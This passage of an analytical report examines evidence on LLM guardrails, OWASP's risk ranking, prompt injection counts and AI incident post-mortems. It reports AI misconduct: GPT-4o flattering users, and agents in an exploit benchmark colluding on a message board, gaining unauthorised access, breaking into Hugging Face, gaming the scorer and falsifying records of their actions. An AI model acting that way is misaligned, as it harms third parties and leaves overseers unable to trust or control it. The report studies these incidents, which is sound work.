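A shared threshold is more useful if it comes with the model version and the test behind it. The *Prompt Guard* page in Mozilla.ai's catalogue of guardrail models gives both. It lists each benchmark result with its dataset, threshold and source, and has a column for possible contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test data during training.

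Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust because a general-purpose model outputs "block" or "allow" according to written instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, observe that developers usually write these instructions by hand and leave them unchanged. They propose setting a maximum share of missed attacks and testing many versions of the instructions on attacks set aside for testing. They calculate a cautious upper limit on each version's true miss rate and discard the version if this limit exceeds the maximum. They then choose the remaining version that blocks the fewest harmless requests.

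This takes more data than many teams have. To be 95 percent confident that a single version misses no more than 1 percent of attacks, a team would have to test it on 299 attacks without a miss, and comparing several versions takes more. The guarantee also holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test, and attackers have good reason to try new ones.

### From code to use

A repository proves that a safeguard exists, and anyone can run the code to see how it works, but the repository can't show whether products use it. In 2025, NVIDIA advised on its *NeMo Guardrails* page against using version 0.17.0 in production. Red Hat now offers the software as part of a commercial AI platform, which is better evidence that companies want it but doesn't show that any particular customer has turned it on.

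GitHub stars are weak evidence of use because a star is only a bookmark. LLM Guard had 1,665 stars in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and about 3,200 by October 2026, according to AppSec Santa. The number nearly doubled although the project's last release came out in May 2025, within a week of the first count. *LLM Guard Is Archived* (Ben, 2026), a post on a competitor's blog, reports that the owners closed the repository to further changes on 9 July 2026. Download counts are also weak evidence, since automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

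Guardrail developers sometimes know more about how their software is used than the code shows. GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026) dates version 0.22.0 of NeMo Guardrails to 22 May 2026. That version includes NVIDIA's first full description of the anonymous usage reports that the software sends unless the user opts out. NVIDIA can use these reports to estimate how many installations are active, though cautious organisations such as banks and hospitals may be the most likely to opt out.

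Even a guardrail in daily use may not reduce harm. Maiorano's filters missed 171 attacks, which Maiorano then sent to a working tutor. The hosting company's filter stopped 71 and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100, so an automated check found no leaked solutions. Maiorano didn't send the tutor the 198 attacks that the filters had blocked. The tutor might have refused all of those too, in which case the filters prevented no leaks. To find out, somebody would have to run the same attacks against the product with the guardrail on and then off.

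## What practitioners say in interviews, surveys and votes

Researchers can ask developers whether they use a guardrail, which an open-source repository can't show. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that someone else trained. They interviewed 18 developers, dropped two interviews that produced nothing useful, and analysed the other 16. They also surveyed 86 people and compared the answers with 874 entries from the AI Incident Database.

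### What developers worry about

The interviewers asked about "AI safety", which the developers took to mean everyday faults such as invented answers, privacy leaks and biased output. If someone brought up a subject like superintelligence, the interviewers steered the conversation back, so the study doesn't show how much developers worry about such risks.

Gao and colleagues sorted the answers into eight concerns. Survey respondents rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Two researchers then labelled every incident with the concerns it illustrated, and an incident could have several labels. Their agreement (kappa) reached 0.71 after two practice rounds. In the table, pre-training data is what the model's maker used, and fine-tuning data is what a developer adds to adapt the model.

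| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance (1 to 5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 66 |
| Data leaks from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 |
| Content of pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 |
| Storage and handling of data | 4 | 4.35 | 27 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 242 |
| Unreliable output | 8 | 4.27 | 440 |
| Harmful or biased output | 13 | 4.24 | 283 |
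| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 270 |

The survey ranking is almost the reverse of the incident ranking, partly because outsiders see only the result of a fault. A newspaper can report that a hiring program was biased without knowing that its training data caused the bias, so the incident counts as biased output. Gao and colleagues likewise note that the database reflects what users experience.

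The incidents also came from different kinds of product than the ones survey respondents were building. Computer vision was involved in 43 percent of the incidents but only 15 percent of the respondents' projects. Gao and colleagues' example of unreliable output is a self-driving car that runs red lights, while someone who builds a customer-service chatbot could reasonably worry more about leaking customers' data than about unreliable output.

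The ratings are too close together to support much of a ranking. Eighty-one percent of respondents called irresponsible use very or extremely important, and its average rating was only 0.03 below that of harmful output. Yet Gao and colleagues conclude from its low score that developers pay it too little attention. Respondents could call every risk important without giving anything up, and most did.

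### What developers do

Developers' practices only partly match their concerns. In the survey, 96 percent of respondents rated checking the pre-training data as very or extremely important. In the interviews, only 3 of the 16 developers described examining what a dataset contained, and 5 described looking up a model's risks. The two groups are different, so the comparison is suggestive. One possible reason is that half of the developers interviewed trusted the companies that supplied their models, data or services. One said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

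Testing was far more common. Fourteen of the 16 tested their systems for failures, though some only tried a few random questions and read the answers. Survey respondents rated their own practices from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical task). Testing averaged 3.22 for problems with a model's behaviour and 2.94 for misuse, a modest gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Collecting user feedback had the lowest average, 2.86, and 12.8 percent of respondents never did it. Teams that don't collect feedback may learn of a failure only when someone complains in public.

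The study is least helpful on guardrails. Seven of the 16 interviewees mentioned filtering a model's inputs or outputs, and one of them used Llama Guard, a filtering model from Meta. To keep the survey short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned. Filtering missed that threshold by one interviewee, and monitoring of inputs and outputs missed it too, so the survey didn't measure how common either practice is.

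Respondents rated staff shortages and poor documentation of models and datasets as their biggest obstacles (4.26 out of 5 each), and 85 percent agreed that they lacked suitable benchmarks. One interviewee complained, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Another worked under a rule that banned "untrusted" third-party software without defining the word, so the team had to decide for itself what counted. These obstacles are plausible, but developers who have skipped a test also have a reason to blame them.

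The samples are unusual too. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users, 13 of whom turned up for an interview, and found the other five developers through their own contacts. Nine of the 16 whose interviews they analysed listed a PhD. For the survey, they recruited 130 people through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and rejected 44, mostly for lack of experience or unconvincing descriptions of their projects. The figures on practice are self-reported, as nobody watched either group at work.

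### What practitioners choose to talk about

Researchers can avoid prompting practitioners with questions by studying talks they have already given. For *Themes of Building LLM-based Applications for Production*, Mailach, Simon and colleagues (2025) collected more than 92 hours of talks from 189 YouTube videos dated 2022 to 2024. They kept only first-hand accounts of building products with language models and left out tutorials, lectures and introductions to tools. A program grouped 4,100 transcript paragraphs by subject, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 topics and eight themes.

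Speakers talked most about design and architecture, especially document retrieval. They also often discussed risks and ethics, even though the researchers had searched for terms like "LLM in Production", not for anything about safety. This suggests, more strongly than the survey does, that practitioners think about risk without being asked.

How much practitioners say about a subject is weak evidence of which risks matter most. An engineer may need 20 minutes to explain a retrieval system and two to warn about prompt injection, yet consider the warning more important. Speakers may also leave out their worst failures because they appear under their own names, often on behalf of an employer.

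### How OWASP makes its list

Unlike the practitioners in the two studies, the voters behind the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications had to choose between risks. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, recalls in an O'Reilly book chapter that he sent a 2023 draft of the list to Jeff Williams without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it. Williams had written OWASP's original list of web risks in 2001. Wilson wanted to know whether the new list looked original and worth pursuing, and Williams was encouraging.

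According to OWASP, the team behind the published list grew to nearly 500 experts, more than 125 of them active. They spent a month proposing risks, wrote up 43 of them, and voted in several rounds until ten remained. Smaller teams then revised each entry, and OWASP opened the entries to public review.

The contributors came from AI companies, security companies, cloud providers, hardware makers and universities. They have seen different failures, but they volunteered, so they aren't a representative sample of practitioners. Some work for companies that sell protection against the risks on the list. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and OWASP (2026) announced several security vendors as new sponsors in a press release. People who sell or build defences against attackers may think of attacks first, but none of this shows that anyone voted dishonestly.

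The latest edition is dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). For the first time, the project checked the vote against a record of incidents. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project had gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for text classifiers to sort into categories. The vote made up three-quarters of each item's final score and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they feared that a single noisy year of data could override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

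| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in retrieval systems) | 8 | 9 |
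| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and by number of incidents, but two other risks ranked very differently. Voters put prompt injection first, yet it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by number of incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes this gap as the widest in the list.

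### How the weighting moves an item

Suppose that the vote and the incident record each give every risk a score from 0 to 100. The combined score is:

combined score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × record score

An item therefore moves a quarter of the way from its vote score towards its record score. The scores below are invented to show the effect and don't come from OWASP.

| Risk (invented scores) | Vote score | Record score | Combined score | Rank by vote | Final rank |
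|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 98 | 20 | 78.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk A | 78 | 76 | 77.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk B | 60 | 40 | 55.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 90 | 52.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Risk C | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Risk D | 46 | 30 | 42.0 | 5 | 6 |

Prompt injection stays first although it has the lowest record score of the six items. Misinformation climbs two places. To overtake another item, an item needs a lead on the record that is more than three times its deficit in the vote. Misinformation trails Risk C by 10 points in the vote and leads it by 50 on the record, so it moves ahead. It trails Risk B by 20 points in the vote, so it would need a lead of more than 60 on the record to overtake it. On this scale, no amount of incident data could close a vote gap of more than 33 points.

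OWASP probably combined scores of some kind rather than ranks, with prompt injection well ahead in the vote. Invicti's description implies that sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures, so averaging ranks with the same weights would have given it 2.0. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best on the record, would have scored 3.5 and lost first place.

### Whether defences explain the missing prompt injections

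OWASP has an explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It calls this a defence effect. Vendors soon repeated the idea as fact, including Invicti, which told readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working". But defences affect only one of the four factors that determine the count:

recorded prompt injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that reach the chosen databases × share that the classifiers label correctly

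The explanation is plausible for some companies. A team can limit what an agent is allowed to do, so that a successful injection causes no harm and nobody reports an incident. Practitioners may also have seen many blocked attacks, in which case their votes would reflect attacks that never appear in a public incident database.

Other evidence fits that explanation less well. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Some common detectors miss many attacks, as Maiorano found with Prompt Guard 2. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk ranks high on the incident record. For the explanation to hold, OWASP would have to show that defences against prompt injection work much better than defences against leaks.

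Another problem is that OWASP treats a low count as a sign of good defence, although a high count would have confirmed that prompt injection deserved first place. Unless somebody measures the defences separately, no count could show that voters had overrated the risk.

Under-recording could also explain the low count. A false answer from a company's own chatbot, or an attack on it, may involve no software package that a vulnerability database could list. The company can change its instructions to the model without telling anyone. Victims may not notice an attack, and when they do, lawyers may keep it out of written records, as Woods and colleagues found with other security breaches.

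The choice of databases could matter even more. Prompt injection ranked third in the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted by hand, with 18 of 100, but missed the top ten in OWASP's record, even though defences should have reduced both counts. None of the 100 advisories concerned misinformation, so the misinformation cases in OWASP's record must have come from another source, probably the database of AI harms.

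*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a similarly sized public collection by emmanuelgjr, shows how much incident counts depend on the rules for inclusion. It counts laboratory demonstrations as well as real attacks, and it has an entry for each type of attack in NVIDIA's testing tool garak. It leaves out cases of bias unless they also involve a security breach. Rules like these would raise the count of prompt injections and lower the count of other harms. When emmanuelgjr announced the collection, each entry had a label showing how carefully it had been vetted, so users could check whether a ranking changes when they exclude the automatically processed entries.

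The remaining possibility is that the classifier mislabels incidents. When a hidden instruction makes an agent send out customer records, the incident involves prompt injection, excessive agency and disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier limited to one label may label the incident as disclosure rather than by its cause, and the cause may be missing from the report.

The classifiers left 1,075 incidents unsorted for lack of detail. If many of those were prompt injections, they alone could have moved the risk into the top ten. If each incident counted once, a risk in eleventh place could have had at most one-eleventh of the 6,639 sorted incidents, or about 600. The comparison with Shifat and colleagues also suggests that prompt injection could have ranked in the top ten, since 18 percent of 6,639 would be about 1,200. However, their advisories could have several labels, so the two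 counts aren't strictly comparable.

Each explanation needs different data to test it:

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Companies' own counts of attempted and successful attacks, before and after they add a defence |
| Successful attacks go unrecorded | A list of known attacks, and the number of them that appear in the databases |
| The choice of databases lowers the count | A separate ranking for each database |
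| Classifiers mislabel prompt injections | Human labels for several hundred incidents, including some that the classifiers left unsorted |

Only companies can supply the data for the first test, and most have little reason to publish them. The other tests are easier to run. The second could start with Willison's list of 17 products with reported data-theft attacks. If most of those attacks are missing from the databases, OWASP could explain the low count by the missing records, without assuming that defences had reduced attacks.

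### Misinformation and unclear categories

Voters may have ranked misinformation low because they don't consider it a security problem. Rich Harang, who works on the security of language models and contributed to an earlier edition of the list, wrote in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (January 2025) that developers should know about misinformation but that it didn't belong on a list of security risks. A voter who agreed could rank it last while knowing that models often invent facts.

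OWASP reasonably argues that when an agent acts on a model's answer, a wrong answer can do as much damage as an attack. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a serious flaw and files an urgent report, which an engineer then loses three hours investigating. The same mistake by an agent with write access could change a live system.

Even so, the number of incidents doesn't measure harm. A thousand wrong answers that users notice may matter less than one theft of medical records. Voters are asked to weigh severity as well as frequency, so their ranking can differ from the incident record without either being wrong. In Gao and colleagues' survey, unreliable output similarly ranked sixth of eight by importance but first by number of incidents, although many of those incidents had nothing to do with language models.

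Harang also found that several categories in the 2025 list overlapped. He thought OWASP hadn't clearly separated data poisoning from supply-chain risks, and the entry on retrieval systems could have been divided among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. If a specialist has trouble separating the categories, a classifier trained to apply them will probably make mistakes, and those mistakes will change the ranking.

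Some of the advice didn't fit the threats either. To prevent leaks of sensitive data, the list suggested homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Harang pointed out that this protects a model and its users' queries from whoever runs the server, but does nothing against a user who sends prompts and reads the answers. The entry on poisoned training data didn't recommend controlling who can change the data, which Harang considered the most important protection.

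Harang called the review "just one guy's opinion" and was glad that the list existed. OWASP has since dealt with one of his complaints, that "system prompt leakage" suggested developers could keep their instructions to a model secret. The 2026 edition renames the entry and tells developers to assume that users can discover anything hidden in the model's context.

A ranking also doesn't show disagreement among the people who produced or use it. Excessive agency ranks third, but Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that restricting agents may leave them less able to find and repair their own security gaps. Maccherone recommends addressing excessive agency by giving agents more agency, directed at the right tasks.

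### Where practitioners' beliefs come from

Research on ordinary programming suggests that experienced people can be confident and still wrong about their own work. In *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016) asked developers at Microsoft what they thought of various claims about software, then compared some of the answers with data from the developers' projects. The developers held strong beliefs, based mainly on personal experience rather than research. These beliefs varied between projects but didn't necessarily match the evidence from each project.

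*Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) gives the number of developers as 564 and describes two other beliefs that failed when tested. Programmers have long feared the "goto" statement, which makes a program jump to another line, but researchers found that it is usually harmless. Many also believe that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program, but a study of 171 industry projects found no evidence of this. Academics had shared that belief, so expert opinion in papers needs testing as much as practitioners' votes do.

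Devanbu and colleagues still thought programmers' opinions were worth studying, because what developers believe affects what they do. A vote can therefore help predict where companies will spend money on security, whether or not the voters are right about the risks. OWASP could improve its method by asking voters whether they had personally dealt with each risk, seen a defence block it, or only read about it. If those who ranked prompt injection first had blocked many attacks themselves, the defence effect would be easier to believe. If most had only read about it, their votes would partly reflect the same public reports OWASP uses to check them.

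## Incident write-ups and incident databases

The incident records that OWASP compared with its vote are only as good as the reports behind them. The most detailed reports are post-mortems. A useful post-mortem gives a timeline and distinguishes the trigger, which set off the failure, from the underlying cause, which is the weakness that let the trigger do harm. In the PocketOS deletion, the trigger was a credential mismatch, and the underlying cause included a token that gave access to the whole account. If the operator fixed only the mismatch, another agent could still find and use the token. Readers also need to know how the operator detected the failure, what damage it did, what the operator has changed, and what is still uncertain.

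### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but likened the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

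| Part of a post-mortem | What OpenAI reported on 2 May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Timeline | The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. Staff changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day. |
| Trigger | An update that combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings |
| Underlying cause | No test for sycophancy before release, and a decision to trust favourable user data over testers' doubts |
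| Detection | Two days of monitoring early use, including user feedback |
| Damage | Risks to mental health and of emotional over-reliance, with no count of people harmed |
| Fix | The rollback, new sycophancy tests, and a commitment to block releases over a model's behaviour |
| Remaining doubt | The account of what went wrong in training is an "early assessment" |

In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added scores based on users' ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so OpenAI thinks the ratings probably rewarded flattery. It also thinks the changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

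Academics could have measured the flattery by questioning the released model, but they could not have written a paper about how OpenAI decided to release it. OpenAI disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt the model was "slightly off", but that it released the model anyway because the automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. It also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the checks before release.

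The admission about the testers is credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. The explanation of the training fault is weaker because outsiders can't check which change was responsible. OpenAI didn't describe any experiment in which it retrained the model without the user ratings, and it didn't publish the test results or the weight of each score.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit security flaws. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and later published a 23-page post-mortem, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and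 Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026).

The accounts differ on why the agents broke in. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that they did it to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They had found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

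OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, includes the mistaken belief about scoring but still lists looking up solutions online as a main cause. The two causes may need different fixes. Better protection for the answers wouldn't stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to satisfy the scorer, but removing impossible tasks, or training agents to report them and stop, might. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

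METR also found that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always in small tests.

On missed warnings, the operator's account is the better source. In July, OpenAI had said only that its security team discovered the activity internally. In the August technical report, OpenAI disclosed three earlier chances to understand the problem:

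- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents in an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July.

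The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. METR could not judge how well OpenAI had handled these warnings, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

METR's independence had other limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced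 some editing decisions, though it stood by its findings.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 chosen by a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR caught the agents doing the analysis making mistakes and could not rule out that they had misled it.

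METR could check its data on the message board by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. Its conclusion about motive depends more on which passages the analysing agents picked out. OpenAI's partial agreement offers some support, but it isn't independent, because OpenAI's report drew on METR's work.

METR did not check OpenAI's claims about its safeguards either. OpenAI said that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so detecting that incident is an easier test than detecting a new one.

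The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have outside researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Hugging Face case supports the proposal, but it also shows why the scope of an outside investigation matters. A team that can examine only the agents' behaviour can't tell the public whether the company should have stopped the agents sooner.

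### Twenty-two failures in one system

Small incidents don't attract investigators the way big ones do, and they usually leave no public account. One exception is *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which contains post-mortems of 22 failures in a personal assistant that Wu runs himself. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, which collect information, write summaries and send them to a messaging app. The failures all occurred between 9 April and 2 June 2026, and in each one the automated checks reported no problem while the system was failing.

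In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and a software fault saved the error messages in place of notes. A language model then turned those messages into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and the assistant sent it to the user as a routine update, months before the real break-in. Wu counts four failures in which the system turned an error into a believable false report. In one of them, though, an ordinary script produced the report after the model failed to respond.

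Wu's post-mortems divide the cause of a failure into three parts: the trigger, an "amplifier" that spread the fault, and a "concealer" that hid it. In the invented crisis, the malformed character was the trigger, and mixing error messages with data was the amplifier. Wu could not prevent every malformed character, but changing one line of code kept error messages out of the data. He argues that operators who fix only the trigger should expect the failure to return in another form.

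The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest case, backups to an external drive failed because the operating system had denied permission. The operating system had also blocked some of the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned empty results, which the assistant recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding the right one in the operating system's log.

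About 70 percent of the failures were discovered when a person read the assistant's output and noticed something odd. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because Wu's selection criteria excluded faults that the tests caught at once. Wu also reviewed 15 of the failures and found that the governance checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them. He judged that, with the checks added afterwards, the system would at least partly block 13 of the 15 kinds of failure from recurring.

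These figures describe one assistant on one computer, with an unusually attentive owner. Wu and the AI model Claude built the system, wrote the post-mortems and classified the failures together, and no one else repeated the classification. Claude also drafted the paper. The figures leave out any failure that nobody had noticed by June, so some failures may have gone unnoticed for more than 60 days. Wu published all the post-mortems and the code, so readers can check the counts, but not whether someone else would have explained the failures the same way.

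Incident write-ups resemble medical case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient. If a patient develops a rash after taking a new drug and recovers after stopping it, the report is reasonable evidence that the drug can cause the rash, and other doctors know to look for it. OpenAI's rollback is similar evidence about its update as a whole, but it doesn't show which of the changes caused the problem. A case report also can't show how common the rash is, because the doctor doesn't know how many people took the drug without trouble. Likewise, Wu's post-mortems establish that an assistant can turn an error message into false news, but not how often other people's assistants do so.

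### How reports become database entries

Editors of incident databases have to decide what counts as an incident. At the AI Incident Database, people review each submission against a set threshold of AI involvement. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Human review produces better records but is slow, and the database is skewed towards prominent incidents and English-language media.

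The OECD's monitor automatically finds incidents in news coverage in many languages. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The automated process makes mistakes that a human editor would probably catch. For example, PocketOS makes car-rental software, but the OECD entry on its deleted database lists the company's industry as "Real estate". The AI-written summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform", which may explain the error.

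An entry also may not correspond to a single event. In August 2026, the monitor classified a news story about rising incident counts as an incident. That entry, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers more than 300 cases from July. If the monitor does this regularly, news about rising counts will raise the count further.

METR's much smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests of models, and two from companies that reported them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents: 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share is probably due more to its publishing such incidents than to its models misbehaving more often. METR can't rule out that companies missed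 or withheld much worse incidents.

METR grades each incident by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involve both. Claude Opus 4.7 assigns the exact score within each grade, although seven of the incidents come from the model's own system card. METR found no case where an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. The falsified records in the Hugging Face transcripts are a reason not to assume this will remain true.

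A coding agent that ignores an instruction rarely makes the news, so news-based databases miss most incidents of this kind. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for them on X instead. They searched for posts that contained a screenshot of an exchange with an AI system or a link to a shared conversation. Their software screened the posts, scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, kept those that scored at least 5, and merged reports of the same event. They identified 698 incidents from more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026.

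They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that the developer or user doesn't share. However, their 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category that includes an agent openly disobeying an instruction. The evidence varies in quality, since a shared link shows the conversation as it took place but a user can crop or edit a screenshot. They found no catastrophic incidents, but found agents in everyday use lying to users and getting around safeguards, behavior that researchers had previously reported mainly from experiments.

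### Whether models can sort the reports

As the number of reports grows, databases rely more on models to classify them. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 10 reports from the AI Incident Database. Two experts separately classified the reports using five schemes for attributes such as severity, cause and type of risk. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels, which the researchers compared with the models' answers.

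The experts often disagreed about severity, with a kappa of 0.31 on a version of the measure that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several models matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on severity, cause and general type of risk. The eight models did worse on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, where four of them agreed with the final labels less often than chance would predict. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the experts' level of agreement on all five schemes.

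That is weaker evidence for the models than it appears. The researchers compared each expert with the other expert's first attempt, but compared the models with labels that both experts had discussed and corrected. A model as good as one expert could therefore score higher than the experts did. The researchers also tested the instructions on the same 10 reports they had used to improve them. On most of the schemes, changing one label could move the score by 10 percentage points. They plan a larger study that will hold some reports back for testing.

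Raters who read the same incident reports often disagree about how severe the harm was, so a chart of "severe incidents" by year drawn from these databases depends partly on who or what did the rating.

### Why a count rises

Incident databases, like forums, count failures but not total use, so a rising count can reflect more use of AI, more attention to its failures, or more harm. Suppose people give agents 10 million tasks a month, 1 task in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and users publicly report one failure in ten. There will be 100 failures and 10 reports a month. If use then triples and users begin to report one failure in five, there will be 300 failures and 60 reports. The count has risen sixfold and total harm has tripled, but the risk per task is unchanged.

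Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for growing interest in scheming. Monthly incidents in their collection rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so that interest probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold, which could still come entirely from more people using agents, or from people giving them longer tasks and more freedom. The researchers would need usage figures from the companies to separate these explanations from a change in the models.

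The same group now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The observatory relies on people, most of them software developers, posting about incidents on X, so it considers the figure an underestimate. Its monthly count nearly doubled between June and July. Users may have been quicker to post about misbehaving agents after the Hugging Face break-in became public in mid-July, but the agents may also have misbehaved more.

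News coverage is just as hard to interpret. The OECD (2025) observed in a note on its monitor that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had fallen as a share of all AI news. Enough additional stories about new products and investment would lower that share even if harm was increasing, so the fall doesn't show that AI became safer.

A total can also rise because the kinds of incident change. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. The share that people caused on purpose has grown every year since 2021. Much of the rise from 233 to 362 may therefore come from people making fake videos, so it is poor evidence that chatbots or coding agents have become less reliable.

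The number of new entries in an incident database also depends on how quickly its editors work. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new entries in the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026 and 148 from May to July. Editors add incidents after they happen, so a large batch may partly reflect a backlog.

### What the law requires companies to report

Most of these records depend on somebody choosing to disclose an incident. California and New York have passed laws that make some reporting mandatory for developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

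These laws should make companies report some incidents to officials that they would otherwise have kept private, but only the most serious ones. California's definition of a reportable incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a flattering chatbot or a small company's deleted database. The public will also see little of what companies report in California, because the state exempts the reports from its public records law and instead provides for an annual summary that doesn't identify the companies. The summary could show that incidents are happening, but practitioners would still need to know an incident's timeline, cause and fix to prevent similar ones.

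## Vendor blogs and company threat reports

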